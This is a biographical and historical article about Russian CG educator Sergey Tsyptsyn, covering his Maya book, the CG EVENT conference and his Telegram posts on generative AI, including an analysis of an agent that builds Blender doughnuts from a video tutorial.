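# Sergey Tsyptsyn: Maya author, CG EVENT founder and commentator on generative AI

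## Tsyptsyn's early career and his book on Maya

Sergey Tsyptsyn (Сергей Цыпцын) is a Russian computer-graphics educator who trained as a physicist, wrote a multi-volume book on the animation program Maya, founded the CG EVENT conference and now writes about artificial intelligence on Telegram. In computer graphics, an artist describes shapes, surfaces, lights and a camera, and a program calculates the image. Visual effects are images that artists make or alter by computer and combine with filmed footage, such as a digital creature walking down a real street. Generative AI, which produces text, images, video, 3D models or code on request, can now make similar pictures from a written sentence. The main reason to read Tsyptsyn on AI is that he has explained the older tools at book length, so he is well placed to judge what the new ones replace.

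### Training in physics

Most of the detail about Tsyptsyn's early career comes from one short speaker biography in English, which reads like promotion. Its heading describes him as chief executive of CG EVENT, scientific researcher and "AI Expert". According to the biography, he has a doctorate in physics and mathematics, a theoretical background in chaotic dynamics and scientific visualization, and many years of research experience. It gives no university, year or thesis title. An English "Ph.D in Physics and Mathematics" usually means the Russian degree of candidate of physical and mathematical sciences, which ranks below the full Russian doctorate, but the biography doesn't include the Russian title.

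Chaotic dynamics is the study of systems that follow exact rules but can't be predicted far ahead. If two copies of such a system start a tiny distance d₀ apart, the gap between them grows for a while roughly as d(t) = d₀·e^(λt), where the positive number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed. If λ is 1 per second, after 14 seconds a gap of one millionth has grown to about one. The equations for these systems seldom have solutions that can be written as a formula, so researchers compute the path step by step and then draw it. Scientific visualization turns such data into pictures, and it has much in common with animation, since both deal with three-dimensional shapes that change over time. The biography gives no date or reason for Tsyptsyn's move from physics to graphics, so it is unclear whether this overlap led to it.

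Outside evidence supports the biography's claim that CG EVENT was founded in 2006. In its notice *CG Event Piter 2016* (2016), Chaos Group, the company behind the V-Ray rendering software, wrote that the conference had "just turned 10". This is little evidence for the biography's claims about Tsyptsyn's degree.

### How Maya works

Maya is a program for 3D modelling, animation and effects. Its original maker, Alias | Wavefront, was a division of Silicon Graphics when its tutorial *Learning Maya 2* came out in 1999. Autodesk owns the program now. Artists build objects out of surfaces, give them materials, and place lights and a camera. To animate, they set values at chosen frames, called keyframes, and Maya fills in the frames between. A renderer then calculates the finished image. Maya also simulates particles and physical motion, and has its own scripting language, MEL.

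*Understanding Maya*, an English tutorial on the Russian student-paper site Smekni!, describes the program as built on a "procedural architecture called the Dependency graph". (Tsyptsyn's "Понимая Maya", whose title also means "Understanding Maya", is a different work.) The graph is a network of nodes. Each node holds attributes, which may be single numbers or whole surfaces, and a rule for computing its outputs from its inputs. A connection carries an output of one node to an input of another. When an artist changes an attribute, Maya marks every value that depends on it as out of date and recalculates those values when it next needs them, for instance to redraw the screen.

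Take a polygon sphere of radius 1. Maya makes three nodes for it. The node polySphere1 holds the recipe, including the radius and the number of divisions. The node pSphereShape1 holds the surface that results, and pSphere1, known as the transform, holds the sphere's position, rotation and scale in the scene. Suppose the artist selects a few faces near the top and pulls them outwards by 0.5 to make a knob. Maya inserts an extrusion node between the recipe and the shape. The artist then makes the sphere slide sideways, from position 0 at frame 1 to position 10 at frame 24, and Maya stores those two keyframes in an animation-curve node. The network now has two branches:

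```
polySphere1 → polyExtrudeFace1 → pSphereShape1
time → animation curve → pSphere1 (sideways position)
```

The artist now changes the radius from 1 to 2. Maya flags everything to the right of polySphere1 on the upper branch, builds the larger sphere, repeats the extrusion on the faces with the same numbers, and sends the result to the shape. It does not recompute the lower branch, which does not depend on the radius. A point on the plain part of the sphere sits at p = c(t) + r·u, where c(t) is the animated centre, r is the radius and u is a fixed direction of length 1. Doubling r moves the points outwards without changing c(t). At frame 24 the centre is still at 10, and the leading edge has moved from 11 to 12. The artist does not have to redo the modelling or the animation.

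The results are not always what the artist wanted, and only someone who knows the network will understand why. The knob looks stubby on the bigger sphere because the extrusion node stores a distance, which is still 0.5. If the sphere was resting on a floor with its centre at height 1, its underside is now below the floor, at height −1. Maya doesn't connect the radius to the transform's height unless the artist links them, which would keep the sphere on the floor at any size. Changing the number of divisions is riskier than changing the radius, because it renumbers the faces and the knob may turn up somewhere else. If the artist deletes the upstream nodes, the surface keeps its current form, but the artist can no longer edit the radius.

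Maya users call that chain of upstream nodes construction history, and it was a selling point. In *О багах и о племени Майя* ("On bugs and the Maya tribe"), on the Russian computer-graphics forum render.ru, Dovganuk asked what made the modelling program Rhino better than Maya. Someone replied with a list of Maya's advantages instead, including construction history, and mentioned a rumour that Rhino's developers would add a history feature in version 3.

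Another render.ru thread, *Подскажите* ("Please advise"), shows a practical use of the connections. A user wanted to model one half of a symmetrical object and have the other half repeat every change. The reply was to take two cubes, cut the connection between the second cube's recipe and its shape, and connect the first cube's shape to the second's. Any change to the first cube's surface then also appears on the second. Each cube keeps its own transform, so a negative scale on the second makes it a mirror image.

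### "Понимая Maya"

Tsyptsyn's book on Maya, "Понимая Maya" ("Understanding Maya"), runs to several volumes, according to the biography. The biography does not give the number of volumes, the publisher, the years of publication or the version of Maya, or describe the book's contents or reception. It calls the book "apocryphal", an odd adjective for a work on software. This seems to be a joke about a text outside the official canon, which would suit a book that Maya's maker did not issue, but it is weak evidence of how the book was published.

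Better evidence exists about the learning materials Russian speakers had in the early 2000s, many of which were in English. In the render.ru forum thread *Помогите с толковой книгой Maya 4.5* ("Help with a decent Maya 4.5 book"), Ambros asked for a book with a thorough course, at any price. A reply gave details of *Maya 4.5 Savvy* by John Kundert-Gibbs and Peter Lee, an 864-page book in English that was priced at 60 US dollars, due in November 2002 and not yet in stock.

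Technical questions were answered in much the same way. In *Maya&Max*, a user of Maya 4.0 asked why polygon objects often vanished during Boolean operations, which add, subtract or intersect two solids. Someone replied in one line of Russian that this happens when the objects have holes where they meet, then added a passage from the English user guide and the path to the file in Maya's installation folder. In *Maya 5.0 LINUX*, a user tried to rotate an object in the view and moved the whole window instead. Someone told them to read the help carefully, since everything was in there, and pasted in the English section on the conflict between Maya's mouse controls and the Linux desktop's. The steps for the two cubes and an answer about keyboard shortcuts were also in English. Outside the forum, the Smekni! tutorial also suggests that learners used English, since it bears the name of a university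 department and a label that marks it as laboratory work in English.

A handful of threads cannot show what share of Russian users depended on English manuals, and the people who answer questions on a forum probably read English more easily than the people who ask them. Translated manuals also seem to have existed. One forum user, who loved *Maya 4 Fundamentals* for the video lessons on its disc, asked whether the disc had a Russian soundtrack to go with the translated text, and thought it a mockery of Russian speakers if not. So there was a need for a large book written in Russian, though other Maya books may already have been available in the language. Whether "Понимая Maya" met that need depends on when it came out, and the biography doesn't give the year.

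The biography makes a much bigger claim, that the book is the only monograph in Russian on 3D animation. This claim depends heavily on what "monograph" means. Librarians use the word for almost any self-contained book, as opposed to a periodical. In Russian academic publishing, it means a scholarly work that examines one subject in full, which excludes textbooks and manuals.

The claim is false on the librarians' reading, because Krainova (2010), *Основы трехмерной компьютерной графики и анимации* ("Fundamentals of three-dimensional computer graphics and animation"), covers this subject in Russian, with Maya 7 as the working example. Togliatti State University published it for students of mathematics and the natural sciences. It is not a counterexample on the academic reading, because its title page labels it a teaching manual ("учебно-методическое пособие").

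Other Russian books on Maya are weaker tests. Chekhlov's 808-page *V-Ray для Autodesk Maya* (2020) covers a renderer that works inside Maya, including engine settings, surfaces, lights, cameras and scene export. Its subject is the finished image rather than movement, but it does show that Tsyptsyn was not alone in writing about Maya at great length in Russian. Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller, lists *Maya 6* (2019), a 602-page reprint with an ISBN from the Russian group. The listed title has question marks where the Russian for "for Windows and Macintosh" would fit. The entry names no author, and the book could well be a translation from English.

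Reading the claim as limited to academic books makes the word "only" defensible, but Tsyptsyn's own book must then count as academic too. A work that explains one commercial program, however deeply, might be a manual, and the biography doesn't say enough about the contents to decide. It is safer to call it a multi-volume Russian book on Maya.

### Teaching

The biography describes Tsyptsyn as an educator without naming a school or a course. Cerebro's *Sergei Tsyptsyn interview* (2009), a post about an interview from March of that year, mentions one course. Cerebro is a project-management system from the company Cinesoft. In the post a speaker, apparently Tsyptsyn, recalls working closely with Cinesoft and Kostya Kharitonov, and says that "we" use the system to upload and play the material produced during the course. The post does not name the course or the school, or make clear who "we" were.

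Another post from that winter, Cerebro's *Dmitry Shirokov interview* (2009), gives some idea of how teaching on such a system worked. It describes students training the way people work on a big project, with Cerebro as the shared system, and links to the online courses of a school called Scream School. The post does not mention Tsyptsyn, and using the same software does not show that he was at Scream School.

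Neither the biography nor the post about his interview mentions a job or certification with Alias or Autodesk. The book isn't evidence of either, since anyone who knows Maya can write about it without the maker's approval. Alias|Wavefront had its own Education Publishing Group for official teaching material, and the credits of the 1999 tutorial list the group's members.

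## The CG EVENT conference

CG EVENT is a conference for people who make computer graphics for films, games and architecture. It met in Moscow, Kyiv and St Petersburg, and online from 2020. Studios explained how they had made particular images, software companies taught people to use their programs, and both looked for customers or staff during the breaks.

Tsyptsyn founded CG EVENT in 2006 and has been its producer since, according to his speaker biography, VK Cyprus Invest's *Sergey Tsyptsyn*. The biography also gives his title as chief executive but does not list his duties. Chaos Group's remark about the conference's tenth birthday in 2016 supports the founding year but does not name a founder.

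Cinesoft, the maker of Cerebro, wrote in Cerebro's *CGEvent-2013 (Moscow) Nov 30* (2013) that it had co-organized the conference for the previous five years, or since about 2008. Its chief executive was Konstantin Kharitonov, presumably the Kostya Kharitonov whom the speaker in the 2009 interview post recalled working with closely. How Tsyptsyn and Cinesoft divided the work is unclear. The notices from exhibitors, hosts and sponsors do not name Tsyptsyn, so the biography is the only evidence for his role.

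In July 2009, Cerebro's *We will be glad to meet you at the CgEvent 2009 Moscow* (2009) invited readers to the sixth CG EVENT, a two-day meeting at Moscow's World Trade Center labelled "SUMMER". That made six meetings in about three years, or roughly two a year.

### Kyiv and Moscow in 2012

On 8 September 2012 the conference met in Kyiv as CG EVENT EURO 2012. The organizers chose Kyiv because work was moving to Ukraine. Studios there charged less than Moscow ones for services such as 3D animation, as UAFilmOffice's *CGI and Visual Effects In Ukraine* (2012) explained. About 1,000 people attended. The director Timur Bekmambetov, whose fantasy films *Night Watch* and *Day Watch* had used effects from Russia and Ukraine, spoke by Skype from the United States about what a Hollywood producer expects of effects studios. Sergey Nevshupov described his career path from Weta Digital, Peter Jackson's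 effects company, to the Vladivostok office of the Russian studio CG Factory (CGF). CGF's head, Alexander Gorokhov, announced a new Kyiv branch that combined two Ukrainian companies.

FILM.UA Group (2012), a Ukrainian film company, hosted the after-party with two partners for more than 250 people. A digital character on the screen copied the movements of a performer in a motion-capture suit.

UAFilmOffice called the Kyiv meeting the "10th annual" conference, but a yearly conference that started in 2006 would have reached only its seventh edition in 2012. Prensario's *Kiev Media Week Ukrainian Content Market gathered 130 buyers* (2012) and FILM.UA Group (2013) both called it the tenth international conference, without the word "annual", and the count had already reached six in 2009. The conferences were evidently numbered by meeting, not by year. The count had reached 21 by July 2017, according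 to SPbPU's *ХХI конференция по компьютерной графике «CG Event -2017»* (2017), a notice from the Polytechnic University in St Petersburg.

Cerebro's *The Winners Take It All. CGEvent-2012* (2012) used the name "Tenth CG Event Moscow" for the meeting of 1–2 December 2012, three months after the "tenth" in Kyiv. Both numbers can be right if the Kyiv meeting was the first outside Moscow. If Moscow had one more meeting in 2009 and one each in 2010 and 2011, those would be the seventh, eighth and ninth. Kyiv would then be the tenth overall, and the December meeting the tenth in Moscow. This explanation is inferred only from the numbering, and a full list of meetings could disprove it.

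The Moscow meeting still went ahead that December, although UAFilmOffice's wording also gives the impression that Kyiv had replaced it. Cerebro counted more than 2,000 professionals in the lobby and six halls of the Holiday Inn Sokolniki. There were almost 90 lectures and seminars in seven parallel sections. A showreel contest, EventReel, had prizes for visual effects, character animation and motion design. More than 200 people voted online, and the second prizes went to companies from Kyiv, Minsk and Moscow.

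### Kyiv in May 2013 and the flood in "Metro"

CG EVENT returned to Kyiv on 25 May 2013 for one day at Master Class, a cultural centre. The main subject was *Metro*, a Russian disaster film released three months earlier, in which the Moscow River floods a metro tunnel and a train derails. FILM.UA Group announced talks by CGF on pre-production, by Boris Lutsyuk and the studio Amalgama FX on the shooting, and by the studio Main Road Post on simulating huge amounts of water.

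The announcement gives no technical details of the water, but most simulated floods work on similar lines. An animator can set keyframes for a train. A flood has far too many moving parts for that, so the artist describes the tunnel, the hole and the amount of water, and a program calculates the motion. In one common method, the program divides the tunnel into small cubic cells, stores a velocity u for the water in each, and scatters particles through the water. It then repeats these steps for every short interval Δt:

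1. Add the effect of gravity, g·Δt, to the velocity in each cell.
2. Correct the velocities for pressure. Water barely compresses, so as much must flow out of a full cell as flows in (in symbols, ∇·u = 0). The program finds the pressures that make this true everywhere, and those pressures turn the water aside when it meets a wall or a carriage.
3. Move the particles along with the corrected velocities.

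The program then wraps a surface around the particles, a renderer calculates how light reflects off and passes through it, and artists combine the result with the filmed footage.

A studio that had simulated the flooding of a whole tunnel had useful experience to share, because the computation required rises steeply with detail. A stretch of tunnel 100 metres long, 5 wide and 5 high, divided into cells 10 centimetres across, needs a grid of 1,000 × 50 × 50 = 2.5 million cells. If the water moves at 10 metres per second and should cross no more than one cell per step, each second of film takes 100 steps. Ripples smaller than a cell disappear, so the artist may want 5-centimetre cells. Halving the cell size raises the totals to 20 million cells and 200 steps per second of film, which is 16 times the work.

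Main Road Post probably used the effects program Houdini. In an interview about later films, SideFX (2017), which makes Houdini, wrote that the studio had used it for large simulations since its founding in 2006. The interview shows how much artists still have to intervene in simulations. The visual effects supervisor Andrey Maximov explained that for *Attraction*, in which an alien ship crashes into a city, the team let the ship push buildings without the buildings pushing back. Debris then accelerated in ways that looked wrong, so the team added soft limits. The studio also generated its buildings from rules, so it could still change the number of storeys late in the work on their destruction. Maya's construction history similarly rebuilds a surface from recorded steps.

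The rest of the Kyiv programme was about business. Ukrainian studios were to present their work and then join a round table on "CG-Kiev. Between East and West". Hewlett Packard and Intel had displays in the foyer, Chaos Group and The Foundry demonstrated software, and Wacom offered prizes for the best works visitors made during the conference. UAFilmOffice published almost the same text, so it does not independently confirm these details. After the event, FILM.UA Group reported on a talk about moving from real to virtual locations by Dmitriy Ovcharenko and Andrei Bogdanov of Postmodern, one of the group's own companies. The report did not mention *Metro*, so the evidence for the *Metro* talks is the advance programme.

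### Customers, staff and software classes

For the Moscow meeting of 30 November and 1 December 2013, Cerebro invited foreign studios to the Meeting Point, a small exhibition where studios met possible customers and contractors. For $625, an exhibitor got a compact booth with a large television panel, a desk and a chair, plus two VIP tickets worth almost $200 each, so the booth itself cost a little over $225. Cerebro said in the invitation that exhibitors would come from Russia, Ukraine, India and China, and claimed that almost every studio at the previous Meeting Point had gained new contacts and contracts. This claim calls for some caution because it came from a co-organizer that was selling the booths.

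Chaos Group's notice about the tenth birthday also announced the first St Petersburg meeting, in June 2016. In 2017 the conference met in St Petersburg on 8 July, in Kyiv on 9 September and in Moscow on 2–3 December. It met in the same three cities in 2019. The notices do not identify who ran the later Kyiv meetings, so Tsyptsyn's part in them is uncertain.

Studios used these meetings to recruit. The Russian animation studio Parovoz (2017) already advertised on the conference's Vacancies Wall, and in Moscow that year it also sent its HR director to an "HR Bar" to talk to job hunters. Parovoz's chief executive, Anton Smetankin, was due at a round table called "HR War 2017: Specialists Deficit Meets Money Deficit and Jobs Surplus". In Kyiv two years later, Lyubov Vozhakina of the game developer Sperasoft was scheduled to speak about finding artists with rare skills and about careers in Russia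 and Poland (Sperasoft, 2019).

The classes were narrower and more practical than the film talks. Room 8 Studio's *Recap* (2017) mentions Maksim Makovsky's class on baking normal maps, held in Moscow in 2017. A game has to redraw its picture many times a second, so its models can't have millions of polygons. The artist makes a detailed model and a simple one. For each spot on the simple model, a program records which way the detailed surface faces and stores that direction as a colour in an image called the normal map. The game then lights the simple model as if the detail were present. The brightness of a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the light, so a spot whose stored direction is 60° away from the light looks half as bright as one that faces it. This makes rivets and wrinkles appear on a flat polygon, although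 its outline stays flat.

Software makers taught classes on their own products, which were useful to artists and also served as marketing. Chaos Group (now Chaos) had a whole room at the 2018 Moscow meeting for talks and classes about its programs. Derivative's undated notice *CG Event* advertises master classes on 3D scenes for interactive installations and on particles that users control in real time.

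The organizers put conversation above instruction. In SPbPU's *Конференция по компьютерной графике CG EVENT 2019* (2019), they described the aim as getting "these mad people" into one place and making them talk to each other. The St Petersburg programme for 29 June 2019 included a "3D battle", in which people built an animated scene in their favourite program to prove which program was best. It also included an unrecorded session called "Kitchen" for things that speakers could not say in an official talk.

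### Attendance

| Meeting | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kyiv, September 2012 | About 1,000 participants | UAFilmOffice |
| Moscow, December 2012 | More than 2,000 professionals | Cerebro, co-organizer |
| Moscow, "every year" as of 2013 | 2,000 professionals | Cerebro, co-organizer |
| Moscow, December 2017 | Over 500 professionals | Room 8 Studio, which sent a speaker |
| Moscow, 2018 | More than 700 listeners in one day for six speakers | Sperasoft, their employer |

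The drop in reported attendance from 2,000 to 500 does not show that the Moscow meeting shrank. Cinesoft was promoting its own event, Room 8 Studio may have estimated the crowd by eye, and neither explained its count. Sperasoft's total could include the same listener at several talks. For Kyiv, Room 8 Studio's *Summing Up CG Event, Kyiv* (2017) gives around 1,000 participants at over 30 sessions. That is close to the 2012 figure, but two round numbers from different sources are weak evidence of a trend.

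### The metaverse edition and after

The last in-person Moscow meeting for which a notice exists took place at the Holiday Inn Sokolniki on 30 November and 1 December 2019, according to Cerebro's *CG Event Moscow* (2019). Cerebro's *CG Event 2020* (2020) announced that the next year's conference would be online, on 12–13 December. The organizers had written in 2019 that no amount of online communication could replace meeting in person. When they announced another online edition, they repeated that talking face to face was far more effective, but added that online discussions "can be bloody effective nowadays".

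That edition was CG Event Metaverse, on 11–12 December 2021. A metaverse is a shared virtual world, usually three-dimensional, in which people meet and trade through digital avatars. Neal Stephenson coined the word in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, and Facebook had renamed itself Meta less than two months before the conference. 80 Level reported beforehand that the organizers planned the biggest computer-graphics event for professionals from Russia and the other former Soviet states. Speakers were to give about a hundred presentations explaining what the metaverse was, how it connected different branches of computer graphics and why people considered it the future.

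The claim about connections was reasonable. A shared virtual world needs modelled places, animated avatars and software that redraws everything as people move, so film, game and architectural artists work on the same project. The 2019 Kyiv meeting had already focused on the use of game engines outside games. The claim about the future has proved less accurate. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a turn from the metaverse to AI in February 2023, and in January 2026 the company began laying off more than 1,000 people from its virtual-reality division. The speakers may have been more sceptical than the advertising suggested.

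There is no clear evidence of a CG EVENT meeting after December 2021, and it is unclear whether the conference still runs regularly. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began about ten weeks later and would have made the old circuit of Moscow, St Petersburg and Kyiv impossible, but it would not explain the lack of an online edition, if there was none. The undated biography still lists Tsyptsyn as the conference's producer and chief executive, and as the founder of THE HUB, a series of IT events held every Friday in Limassol, Cyprus. The address of his Telegram channel still contains the conference's name.

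## His Telegram channel and commentary on generative AI

Tsyptsyn's Telegram channel is titled "Метаверсище и ИИще", and its address is @cgevent. His speaker biography lists AI first among its subjects. The others are graphics, "digitization of the world, digital people and other cyberpunk topics". Telegram is a messaging service on which a channel lets one author post to any number of subscribers, who can forward the posts.

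The title, which roughly translates as "The Whopping Great Metaverse and the Whopping Great AI", is a grammatical joke. Russian speakers add the suffix -ище to a noun to indicate enormous size, so "дом" (house) becomes "домище" (whopping great house). The effect can be admiring or mocking. Tsyptsyn adds the suffix to "метаверс" (metaverse) and "ИИ", the Russian abbreviation for artificial intelligence.

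It is not clear when he started the channel, gave it this title or first posted about AI. The names suggest that the conference came first, then the metaverse (the theme of the conference's 2021 edition) and then AI. This is weak evidence, because the owner of a channel can change its title and address at any time.

Tsyptsyn was scheduled to speak on a panel about investing in AI businesses on 28 May 2024, at a congress in Limassol, Cyprus. *Congress Program 2024* lists four other panellists for the one-hour session, including Marat Karpeko, chief operating officer of the games company Wargaming. The moderator was Kyriacos Kokkinos, a former deputy minister for research and innovation. The programme describes Tsyptsyn in the same words as the heading of his biography, so the two probably share a source, and the description is not an independent judgement of his expertise. There is no record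 of what he said.

Limassol is also home to THE HUB, Tsyptsyn's Friday IT events. The biography does not give their starting date, typical programme or attendance. THE HUB is separate from Cyprus_iT, another weekly technology meetup in the city, which Oleg Reshetnikov founded. Cyprus Mail's *Limassol tech meetup evolves into global community* (2026) reported that Cyprus_iT had held more than 444 meetings by May 2026, with over 40,280 visits, or about 90 a week. Limassol evidently has an audience for such evenings, but these figures don't show how many people go to THE HUB.

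### The doughnut post

The best evidence of how Tsyptsyn writes about AI is a short post that another Russian-language Telegram channel, derplearning, forwarded in full in *Claude Code* (2026). The forwarded copy has no date, but it links to a post on X whose ID number encodes the time of posting. That post dates from 23 February 2026, so Tsyptsyn wrote his on that day or later.

He opens by announcing that the gasket between the monitor and the chair is no longer needed, meaning that the machine can run without its user. He is adapting an old joke among computer technicians, who blame a fault on "the gasket between the chair and the keyboard" when they mean the user.

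Tsyptsyn then reports that a "dude" has made an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, that watches a YouTube tutorial and then makes doughnuts in Blender, a free 3D program similar to Maya. He argues that, with so many tutorials on YouTube, agents no longer need the "кожаные", since they can watch a video for the task at hand and produce code, 3D, 2D, user interfaces and whatever else the "кожаные" slowly toil over. His verb for the toiling, "кропать", means to scribble laboriously, usually at something not very good.

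"Кожаные" ("leather ones") means people. Russian uses "кожа" for both skin and leather, so the word describes humans as a robot might see them, as bags of hide. Tsyptsyn did not need to explain it to his readers. It also appears in a derplearning item about a Claude Code update that would let a programmer go for coffee while Claude dealt with review comments from the "кожаные".

### How an agent could make a doughnut

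Under the heading "of interest", Tsyptsyn drops most of the slang and reports that the learning and watching took an hour, and that the agent wrote a new "MCP" and ran this in a loop to improve the results. He does not explain how this worked, but the general method is well known.

Claude Code runs a language model in a loop. The model writes a command or some code, the computer runs it, and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. Since Claude accepts text and still images, the agent probably "watched" the lesson as a transcript with frames taken from the video. One frame every five seconds would turn a 20-minute lesson into 240 pictures. The agent keeps the instructions it collects in its working text or saves them in files. The model itself does not change, so without those files the agent would have to process the lesson again next time.

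MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. A programmer, or in this case the agent, writes a small connector that offers the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model asks for a tool by name, the connector carries out the request inside the program, and the result goes back to the model. Blender is well suited to this because it accepts commands in the programming language Python. One line makes the dough:

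```
bpy.ops.mesh.primitive_torus_add(major_radius=1.0, minor_radius=0.25)
```

The shape is a torus, a tube bent into a ring. The major radius R runs from the centre of the hole to the middle of the tube, and the minor radius r is half the tube's thickness. With R = 1 and r = 0.25, the hole has radius R − r = 0.75 and the whole ring has radius R + r = 1.25, so it looks more like a hoop than a doughnut. An agent that renders the scene and compares it with a frame from the lesson can detect the mismatch and raise r to 0.5, which shrinks the hole's radius to 0.5 and increases the ring's to 1.5. For the icing, the agent can copy the upper part of the surface, thicken it and scatter sprinkles over the top.

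Repeated runs improve only what the agent checks. If it always renders the doughnut from above, a gap under the icing won't show in the image, and the agent may stop without fixing it. Tsyptsyn does not explain how the agent judged its results or whether a person helped.

He quotes a line in English about the equipment, apparently from the post on X: "Each worker computer has Blender, Unreal, ComfyUI and Windows MCPs". Unreal is a game engine, and ComfyUI is a program for generating images in linked steps. According to the same line, all of this is custom, and a coordinating program, the orchestrator, can start copies of Claude Code on the worker computers. The hour of learning therefore doesn't include the time it took to build the system.

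### Are people no longer needed?

The demonstration supports part of the claim. An agent that can follow lessons made for people has many to learn from, and its owner doesn't have to write special instructions for every program. If it can also write its own connectors, it can start using software that nobody has prepared for it. These advantages would apply to Maya as well as Blender.

But a doughnut is a poor test of learning from video. Thanks to a popular YouTube course, it is the classic first exercise for people learning Blender, and there are many written versions online. Claude may have learned most of the steps in training, before it was given the video. A fairer test would run the agent with and without the video, on an object that few people have described in writing. Tsyptsyn doesn't mention such a comparison.

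People were also involved throughout, recording the tutorial and building the agent. A paying customer usually wants their own product or character rather than the object from the lesson. It has to fit files they already have, and they can refuse the result.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to that situation. It collects 240 projects, most of them past jobs bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median job took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. An agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it. Its automation rate is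 the share of projects it passes.

The evaluators judge each delivery as a whole because Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. For example, a doughnut could have dough, icing and sprinkles and still not meet those standards.

In October 2025, about four months before Tsyptsyn declared the person at the screen unnecessary, the best agent completed only 1 job in 40, an automation rate of 2.5%. Later models have done much better. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 reports a rate of 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 20.8%.

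A success rate of 41.3% is far from making people unnecessary, but it is high enough to change what a customer does. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a freelancer only if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the freelancer charges H, the attempt saves p·H on average, so it is worthwhile if the agent's fee and the cost of checking its work total less than p·H. For the median $200 job, that limit was $5 in October 2025 and is about $83 with Fable 5.2, assuming that the agent does as well on a $200 job as on the others and that the client can recognize a failure. The higher limit leaves enough money for a careful check, which $5 did not. The freelancer would then lose some jobs outright, though someone would still have to write the brief and check the work.

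The scores are less informative about computer graphics in particular, because the index covers 23 categories of work and the overall rate could rise sharply from gains in some of them while animation lagged. 3D animation was one of the kinds of work the researchers advertised for, and the projects include game development, product design and architecture. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D and motion design, and lists interactive 3D worlds and animations made "in code" among its abilities. Writing an animation as code is a different job from taking over a studio's half-finished Maya scene, where the next artist has to be able to edit the result.

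The selection of projects also leaves out some of what graphics studios do. The researchers excluded work that required dealing with other people, which rules out the rounds of comments from a director or client that shape most shots in a film. They also excluded deliveries in proprietary formats that their viewing platform could not readily display. This may well have removed scene files from commercial 3D programs, though finished renders and videos would have been accepted. For both reasons, 41.3% could overstate how much studio work an agent can take over. However, the jobs in the index are far longer than a beginner's exercise, and an agent that fails a whole project may still save an artist hours on parts of it.

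### Jokes and opinions

The post reads as mock despair about artists losing their jobs rather than a considered forecast. The gasket and the "leather ones" are stock jokes, and he misspells Blender as "Блендор", apparently for fun. Mock despair seems to be common in this corner of Telegram, where readers know not to take every sentence at face value. For example, derplearning ends the item about the Claude Code update by announcing that "we" are doomed once again.

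Despite the jokes, Tsyptsyn evidently does think that video lessons made for people can also teach agents, that this applies to code and 2D work as much as to 3D, and that people are slow by comparison. The three details he picks out are all about method. He doesn't say how good the doughnuts looked, which is odd for someone from computer graphics, where customers pay for the picture. But the post came with a video, so he may have left readers to judge for themselves.

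One forwarded post is a small sample, and derplearning may have chosen it because it was funny. The post doesn't cover who should count as the author of an agent's work, or whether the people who made the tutorials should have a say in how agents use them. Tsyptsyn's views on AI safety and regulation are unknown.
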